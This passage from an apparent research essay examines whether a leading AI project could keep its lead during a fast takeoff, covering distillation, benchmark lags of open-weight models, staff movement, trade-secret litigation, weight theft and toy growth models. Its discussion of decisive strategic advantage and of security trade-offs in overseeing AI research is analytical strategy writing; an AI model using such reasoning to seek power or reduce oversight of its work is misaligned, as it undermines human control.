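where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the student gives to the rival's answer. The loss is lowest when the student answers those prompts just as the teacher would. The follower doesn't need to know how the rival trained its model, and it gets worked examples that would be expensive to produce by hand.

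DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares distillation with doing the work again, using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on examples produced with R1. For a smaller model, copying a better one took less computing power and worked better than rediscovering the skill. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

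The follower doesn't learn the teacher's design, its training method, or what the developers tried and rejected, and it learns little about tasks that its prompts don't cover. The training loss also doesn't reward the student for outperforming the teacher. A follower can partly overcome this by keeping only the answers that pass a check, or by using the teacher to grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, but it is then doing its own research with the rival's model as a tool.

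In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, most of the exchanges came from MiniMax and only about 150,000 came from DeepSeek, which used some of them to have Claude grade answers. Anthropic also said that within a day of its releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. In the same month OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models.

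The accusers produced these counts themselves, and Anthropic used them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The counts measure how much the companies asked, which is a poor guide to how much they learned. But if the account of MiniMax is right, part of its progress depended on access to the leader's newest model. A company like that can stay close behind the leader as long as the leader keeps selling access.

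In an 80,000 Hours interview, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguished two kinds of "fast follower". One company builds everything independently and happens to be four months slower. Another stays close by watching the leader, imitating it and perhaps distilling its models. Both would be four months behind today, but the imitator would fall further behind if the leader stopped releasing its models. Leicht wasn't sure that the best models would remain available.

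### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The two averages are hard to reconcile. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so by that comparison 8 points corresponds to more than eight months of OpenAI's progress. Some models in Epoch's data also lagged by more than four months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out the same month and almost exactly matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The scores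 are uncertain by several points, so a different rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can easily change the lag by months.

For the same reason, the gap may not have widened since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months, or about 7 points. Epoch said then that 7 points was similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are only 2.7 points apart in its 2026 data, so the scale has changed.

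Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking skills in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

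AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considered this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

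These lags are all for the best open model. A typical open-weight developer is further behind, just as the average follower in the calculation above is much slower than the first. The leader's closest competitors are other companies with closed models. In Epoch's 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came within half a point of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after Gemini's release.

Epoch counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Some of these changes may be noise. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 on the index in December 2025, 0.2 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored three weeks earlier, but the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide.

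Staggered releases can also make the public lead change hands when no company has overtaken another internally. Suppose company A is always two months ahead of company B internally, and each releases its best model every six months. A releases in months 0, 6 and 12, and B in months 3 and 9. B's month 3 model is as good as what A had in month 1, so it beats the one A released in month 0. The public lead changes hands four times in a year, even though B is never ahead internally.

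The changes are still good evidence against a large and growing lead. If A were eight months ahead, B's release in month 3 would be worse than A's in month 0, and A would lead all year. Whatever insights the main companies kept from each other between 2024 and mid-2026 did not keep any of them ahead for long.

### Catching up with less computation

Followers usually have less computation than the leader, so their lag depends on how quickly the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is sometimes called catch-up progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can use distillation, published methods, and data from better models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated in December 2025 that the computation needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of 60 a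 year. For algorithmic progress in general, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 3 a year in 2024 and 6 a year in 2025.

The conversion formula from earlier, t = ln m / ln g, gives the delay for a follower with one m-th of the leader's computation:

| Follower's computation | g = 3x a year | g = 6x | g = 60x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 50 months | 31 months | 13 months |

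The highest rate best fits the lags of open-weight models, if their developers really have about a tenth of the leaders' computation. But such a rate is hard to estimate from pairs of models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about an 86th of the training computation by Epoch's rough estimates. Taken literally, that is a rate of about 3,000x a year. More likely, Grok 4 got unusually little out of its computation, or Epoch's estimate for it, which is marked as speculative, is wrong. If K2.5 learned from another model's outputs, the comparison also leaves out the computation used to train that model.

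A high catch-up rate means that a follower can soon reach the leader's old position, though it may not have been able to get there first. If imitation is easy, many projects can stay close behind a leader even when none of them can find the next insight alone.

### What these lags leave out

All these figures compare released models, so they understate how far ahead a leader is if it holds its models back longer than its followers do. Reasoning models are probably an example. Press reports from November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve some mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to the work that became o1. If those reports are right, R1 came at least 14 months after OpenAI's first promising results, though only four months after o1-preview.

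Estimates of the average lag are also biased because they count only the gaps that followers have closed. A lag of four months means that some open model has reached the level of a closed model from four months earlier. An advance that nobody has matched yet doesn't appear in the average. This matters for the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

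Benchmarks may also make followers look better than they are. A developer can train on problems that resemble public tests, and a distilled model may be good at whatever its makers asked the teacher model about. Open models tend to lag further on tests whose questions are private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on an unusual test that asks models to reason about photographs of furniture assembly. The Decoder reports that, in tests AISI ran with its American counterpart, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

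Other evidence favours the followers. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated open models, because it had not tried to get the best performance out of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. For a follower in a takeoff, though, the weakness on new kinds of problems matters more than these successes, because finding the next insight about intelligence is a new kind of problem.

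The main uncertainty is what would happen if a leader showed its rivals nothing. Every short lag measured so far comes from a period when followers could see what the leading models did and, in most cases, pay to use them. A company that restricts a model to selected customers makes it much harder to distill, but if it announces what the model can do, rivals still learn that the approach works. To prevent that, it would also have to keep the result secret, as GCHQ did.

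## Staff movement, theft and secrecy

British law made it a crime for GCHQ's mathematicians to tell outsiders what they had found. An AI researcher in San Francisco, by contrast, can resign and start work at a rival within days. The old employer keeps its files, but the researcher still knows what they learned there.

### What papers and products leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, and often could not. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how it spread among seven British laboratories that were learning to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the laser in early 1968 but kept it classified until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

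Eighteen months after the announcement, Collins could not find anyone who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone moved to another laboratory for a long period.

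The articles left out details such as the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Often the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory had the equations for the electrodes' shape but thought the machining had to be very precise, and couldn't make them. Another laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

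Scientists also withheld information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others welcomed visitors and answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask. OpenAI's graphs of o1's performance fit the laboratory member's description fairly well.

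Collins still did not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications. Visiting was easy, so nobody had much reason to struggle on with the articles. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay, in which Western laboratories managed to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire only after about 20 years. It attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

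The atomic bomb is a harder test, because the leak was about as complete as a written leak can be. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi. Shortly before, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they had argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

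The four years the Soviet Union took to copy the American bomb don't show how much know-how it lacked, because much of its effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Britain is better evidence that people who leave a project don't take all of its knowledge with them. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's copy also took longer than the original. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, and a few returning scientists could hardly have known everything the staff had learned. Similarly, a rival that hires five people from a leading AI project can hardly expect them to know everything that project has learned.

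Software is easier to copy than a laser, since a rival with the training program can run it. But a researcher also remembers which experiments failed and which promising results disappeared in larger runs. That knowledge could be very valuable if, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, small tests can mislead a team about what works at scale.

### Non-competes and job changes

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all of them since 1872. Ronald Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that this rule helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston, since Massachusetts enforced non-competes. He thought the rule had made possible the culture of changing jobs that others had credited for California's lead.

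Gilson's argument depends on how hard tacit knowledge is to police. Trade-secret law protects particular pieces of information, and an employer who sues has to show that a former employee used them. A non-compete is easier to enforce because the employer only has to show where the person now works. Each company would like to keep its own staff and hire freely from others, but if every company uses non-competes, they all lose the knowledge that new employees bring. Gilson argues that California's courts prevented this outcome.

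Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, checked whether people in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often than people elsewhere. They used a monthly government survey in which people report whether they still work for the same employer as the month before, and looked at college-educated men in the computer industry between 1994 and 2001. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employer by 0.8 percentage points a month, compared with an average of about 2% in the sample. A monthly rate of 2% means that about 21% of people change employer at least once in a year, and 2.8% means about 29%.

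Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, as Gilson's explanation predicts. But in other industries Californians didn't change jobs more than people elsewhere, although the same law covered them. The law may matter mainly where rival firms badly want each other's staff, or California's computer industry may have differed in some way unrelated to the law.

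Michigan provides a cleaner test. In 1985 the state replaced its antitrust laws and, apparently by accident, repealed its 1905 ban on non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to track inventors' job moves and compared the change in Michigan with the change over the same years in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Moves by Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to those states. The fall was larger for inventors with narrow specialities or skills tied to their employer's own technology.

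Patent records miss anyone who moves and then doesn't patent anything, so the 8% is rough. It suggests that enforcing non-competes slows staff movement but doesn't come close to stopping it. Neither study measured whether knowledge moved with the staff. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999) used patent citations to study this in the semiconductor industry and found that local flows of knowledge followed the engineers who changed firms.

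### Movement between AI laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all employ researchers in California, where they can't rely on non-competes. In the middle of 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several of its rivals for a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is a competitor's account, and offers on this scale can't have been typical. Still, Meta already had plenty of computation and could read everything its rivals published, so it must have thought that these people had something it couldn't get in other ways. (It also gains something by depriving its rivals of them.)

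Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI's advantage in know-how over Meta equalled five to nine months of progress. New staff who brought all of that know-how to Meta would close the gap. But Meta's new staff arrived too late to matter much for the best-known insight of the period, the one behind o1. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, joined Meta about nine months after OpenAI released o1-preview. By then, DeepSeek had been giving away a comparable model, with a description of how it was trained, for five months.

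People who leave can also start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first public Claude model in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and a year later Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic reported. So experienced people with enough money can build a serious competitor in two or three years, which is fast for an industry but much too slow for a takeoff that lasts months. In a takeoff that short, people who left could help only a rival that already had its staff and computers in place.

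Outside California, employers can use non-competes to delay staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of up to a year on some of its British staff, while continuing to pay them. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. After a year out of work, a researcher's knowledge of details will be out of date because the field's methods will have changed, but a deep insight will lose much less of its value. For example, someone who learned calculus in 1670 and kept it secret for a year could still have taught others something new.

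Staff move more in some directions than in others. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. If the best people want to join whichever company is ahead, movement between companies can widen a lead as well as narrow it. A company in the early stages of a local takeoff would be an attractive place to work, and its shares would give existing staff a strong reason to stay.

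### How long a secret survives its staff

Suppose n people understand an insight well enough to rebuild it elsewhere, and each has a chance h per month of moving to a rival that could use it. If they decide independently, the average wait for the first such move is

1 / (n·h) months

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found a job-change rate of 2% a month in the computer industry. If we assume that one move in ten is to a capable rival, h is roughly 0.2% a month.

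| People who know | Average wait for the first move | Chance that nobody has moved after 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 89% | 62% |
| 100 | 5 months | 30% | 1% |
| 500 | 1 month | 0.2% | practically none |

The figure of one in ten is a guess, and the calculation treats every move to a rival as a complete leak, which is too pessimistic for the leader, as the bomb and the laser show. It also ignores that people often leave in groups. But it does show that how long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. A secret shared by ten people could easily outlast a six-month takeoff, but one shared by a whole research department probably would not, unless its members had to wait before joining a rival. A twelve-month non-compete adds twelve months to the wait in every row, so if everyone who knew the secret had signed one, nobody who left during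 a takeoff of less than a year could help a rival before the takeoff ended.

### What the courts can stop

An employer that can't use a non-compete can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok chatbot who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. CCN's *Elon Musk* reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case went on and was not a finding that Li did what xAI alleged.

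xAI got its court order against Li within weeks. In a short takeoff, that speed matters more than the eventual verdict, because keeping one person away from one kind of work for a few months has much the same effect as a non-compete. But xAI could ask for the order because it claimed to have evidence that files were copied. If Li had taken only what he remembered, xAI would have had little evidence to show a judge.

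xAI then sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had poached its staff to get at source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her remark that xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she added that xAI had alleged no facts showing that any of them used stolen secrets once they were there.

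She let xAI revise its complaint, and on 15 June 2026 she dismissed the new version for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She held that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

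Lin ruled only on whether xAI had described a case worth hearing, so no court has examined whether any of xAI's know-how reached OpenAI. A trial would have raised the harder problem of proving that OpenAI had used it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, asks how a company could ever show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a rival's model. Unlike a copied product, which can be compared with the original, a training trick has its effect somewhere among the model's billions of numbers, and the rival could plausibly have thought of it independently.

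The ruling therefore still allows insights to spread when staff change jobs. Eight people can move from one laboratory to another and work with everything they have learned, and their old employer needs evidence of more than that to win.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, was found guilty of economic espionage. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The material covered Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. In a document that Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes from the indictment,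 the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States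 sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen at the sentencing, but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his August ruling, which called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In August he was deciding whether Ding was working for a government, and at the sentencing he was deciding how much Ding deserved to be punished. The August description is more interesting for anybody trying to keep a secret, because it means that one disorganised employee was able to go on taking files for most of a year.

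The convictions are for taking the files, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone built anything from them. If the experience with the bomb is a guide, "replicate and upgrade" would have been much harder than it sounded, even for someone who had worked on the system. The legal process was also slow by the standards of a takeoff. Prosecutors first charged Ding about 22 months after the first upload, the jury convicted him after 44 months, and the judge sentenced him after 51. The prospect of such punishment might deter theft, but it would come too late to restore a project's lead.

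### Firms that rely on secrecy

Companies themselves think secrecy works reasonably well. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. They asked the laboratories' managers for what share of their recent innovations each kind of protection had been effective. These are the average answers:

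| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (being first) | 53% | 38% |
| Related manufacturing capacity | 46% | 43% |
| Related sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy ranked well ahead of every other form of protection for processes, which include methods of training a model, but it still did not work for about half of all new processes. The managers were also judging their own efforts, and "effective" doesn't specify how long the protection lasted. When Levin and colleagues asked a similar group about duration, the most common answer for a major unpatented process was one to three years.

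The trading methods of Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund founded by the mathematician James Simons, may be the most impressive long-held secret in business. Its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Competitors knew the fund had found something that worked and had a strong incentive to look for it, so the case is an exception to the pattern in which a visible success soon produces imitators.

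Two Renaissance researchers left for Millennium, another hedge fund, and in 2003 Renaissance sued, alleging that they had taken trade secrets. The researchers denied it, and the parties eventually settled, so no court ruled on the claim. Renaissance's Medallion fund kept making very high returns for years afterwards. Either the researchers did not bring enough with them to reproduce its system, or what they brought did not spread far enough to hurt the fund's returns.

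If 0.2% of informed employees left for capable rivals each month, a firm with 300 of them would lose about seven a year, or more than 200 over three decades. Renaissance presumably lost far fewer. It closed Medallion to outside investors but let its staff invest, so anyone who left gave up a share in an exceptionally profitable fund. Staff also signed strict confidentiality agreements. An AI company with a large lead could use its own shares to give staff a similar reason to stay.

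But Renaissance has no customers who use its system. It makes its money by trading, each trade reveals very little about its method, and the fund has stayed small enough to need little outside capital. An AI company that sells access lets millions of people examine what its model can do. Renaissance is therefore a good comparison for a project that has stopped selling access, but not for the AI companies of 2026.

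### What secrecy costs

To protect a secret from departures, a project can divide it into compartments, so that no one person knows enough to rebuild the whole. Suppose 100 people each know one of five parts of an insight, with 20 people to each part, and a rival needs someone from every group. At the same rate of 0.2% a month, the average wait for a departure from any particular group is 25 months. The wait until all five groups have lost someone is

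25 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 57 months

Without the compartments it was 5 months. A rival with four of the five parts might work out the last one, so the true benefit would be smaller, but could still be large.

Secrecy slows the people who keep it. Collins found that the British laboratories mostly avoided helping each other because they felt they were competing, and he estimated that working together would have saved one of them perhaps six months and £2,000 on the electrodes alone. Restricting what colleagues can tell each other also slows work within a single organisation. During the Manhattan Project, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos, against the instincts of the general in charge, because he thought they could not solve their problems without it. That openness probably also helped Fuchs learn as much as he did.

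Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how much they slow the work. Suppose a project is four months ahead of rivals that advance at the project's old speed. If secrecy slows the project by a fifth, it loses 0.2 months of its lead every month and the whole lead in 20 months. That would be serious over two years, but over a six-month takeoff the project would lose only about five weeks, which could be worth accepting.

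A project that keeps its work secret also loses criticism and improvements from outsiders, as Hanson argued about UberTool. Secrecy makes hiring harder too. Scott Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let their scientists publish could pay them less. An AI company can solve that problem by paying more, but outside criticism would be harder to replace, at least until the company's own AI systems could supply it.

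### When AI systems make the discoveries

AI systems already do part of the research at the leading laboratories. If they come to make the important discoveries, staff movement will spread less knowledge, because a rival can't recruit the system that had the idea and the leader needs fewer people who understand the result. In the earlier calculation, cutting that number from 100 to 10 raises the average wait before one of them moves to a rival from 5 months to 50.

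Someone who did not help with the discovery but read a summary of it may also be able to pass on the central idea. An insight as compact as Clifford Cocks's can be explained in a short conversation. To prevent such leaks, the project would have to limit who reads the AI's reports, which would leave fewer people checking its work. Supervisors who want to know what their systems are doing would therefore conflict with security staff who want as few people as possible to know.

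People who no longer do the research also stop acquiring tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi found that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers in the 1990s, and that the number was shrinking as people retired. A laboratory whose AIs do the experiments could end up with even fewer experienced researchers. Someone leaving such a laboratory would take knowledge more like the bomb sketch Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union than like an experienced designer's judgement.

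However, a sketch might be more useful now than it was in 1945. Soviet engineers had to spend years developing the missing skills themselves. A follower a few months behind would have AI systems that could fill in the details by trying thousands of variations, if it had enough computation for the experiments. A follower with less capable AIs would have a greater need for the leader's staff or the leader's AI system itself. Automation therefore makes leaks through staff rarer, but it may make each leak more useful to a strong rival.

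When an AI does the research, much of the tacit knowledge is in the model's weights, which anyone with access can copy exactly, unlike a person's experience. A rival that steals the weights gets everything the model learned in training and can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas hiring a researcher brings only that person's share of the know-how. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive.

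That changes which kind of security matters. Someone who obtained Ding's files would still have had to build the machines they described, whereas a stolen model already works and the thief mainly needs chips to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND catalogued 38 general ways attackers might get at a model's weights, and thought that holding off the most capable states would require protections that did not yet exist. The risk grows with the number of places that hold a copy. A company that serves customers has to run its model in many data centres, some owned by competitors, while one that keeps its best model for internal research can confine it to a few.

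A model's weights don't include discoveries it makes after training ends, unless its developers train it further on them. Until then, those discoveries exist in its notes, code and experimental records. Someone who stole only the weights might use them to find the same insight again, perhaps quickly, but would need computation to do so. Stealing only the records would give a thief the insight but not the ability to find the next one. A thief with both would start level with the leader, apart from any difference in computation, but would fall behind again if the leader could do research faster.

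Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, whereas it notices when a researcher resigns and usually learns where they went. A leading project whose weights had been copied could go on planning as if it were a year ahead when its nearest rival was already running the same system.

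## How long a lead must last for takeoff to be local

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That lag is short compared with a ten-year takeoff but much longer than a six-week one.

### The same lag at different speeds

Suppose that capability doubles every D months, and that a follower always reaches the leader's current level L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

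2^(L/D)

A leader four months ahead is about 1.5 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every seven months, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 170,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

Nick Bostrom compared the lag between projects with the speed of takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before a second project starts one. If it lasts decades, several projects could easily go through it together. A takeoff lasting months or years could go either way.

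The formula implicitly assumes that the follower still needs four months to catch up when everything else is happening thirty times faster. The follower's own AIs would speed up the research part of that delay, but other parts, such as waiting for chips or for the leader to release a product, might take as long as before. The table compares three cases. In the middle one, two of the original four months are research that speeds up in step with progress, and the other two months don't shrink.

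| Capability doubles every | Lead if the lag stays at 4 months | Lead if half the lag speeds up | Lead if all of it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 week | 170,000 times | 500 times | 1.5 times |

The size of a lead also depends on how people measure capability, unless they measure the lead as a lag in months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

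### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Paul Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at over 30%. He later realized that he had mistakenly treated the lag as fixed.

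Kokotajlo disputed the usual objection to local takeoff, that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all the public innovations plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the project with the most private innovations has the most to work with. If having more innovations helps a project find new ones, that project's private stock also grows fastest.

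In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. It is a year ahead if everyone finds 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if everyone finds 1,000.

He compared two projects that keep everything to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. He thought keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

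The correction seems right. The table's fixed-lag column applies if each project relies on its own discoveries. Today's leading companies all build on the transformer and much other shared work, so for now a fixed lag overstates the value of a head start. It would become more realistic if a leader's own AIs produced most of the progress that the leader uses. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

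### A model with two projects

A toy model can show how the routes by which knowledge spreads compete with the advantages of being ahead. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Let b be the extra yearly growth that each unit of lead brings, and let s be the yearly rate at which spillovers close the lead. Then

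dx/dt = (b − s)·x

and the lead after t years is x(0)·e^((b−s)t). If spillovers alone would halve x in six months, s is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.39. With b = 0.5, x halves in about nine months. With b = 3, it doubles in about five.

Because x is a logarithm, halving it turns a sixteenfold lead into a fourfold one, and doubling it turns a fourfold lead into a sixteenfold one. Suppose a project finds a secret insight that makes its AI ten times as capable as its rival's:

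| Extra growth from being ahead (b) | Lead after six months | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.39 (equal to s) | 10 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 170 times | 100,000 times |

The insight raises x once. After that, the lead lasts only if b is at least as large as s, however brilliant the insight was. The bottom row is not a forecast, since any real project that kept growing like that would run short of chips or electricity.

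An insight that comes too early may also be wasted. If b is 0.5 for the first two years, a tenfold lead shrinks to about 1.5-fold. If AI then becomes good enough at research to raise b to 3, the project needs another 13 months to get back to tenfold. A rival that found a threefold insight just before b rose would be in a better position.

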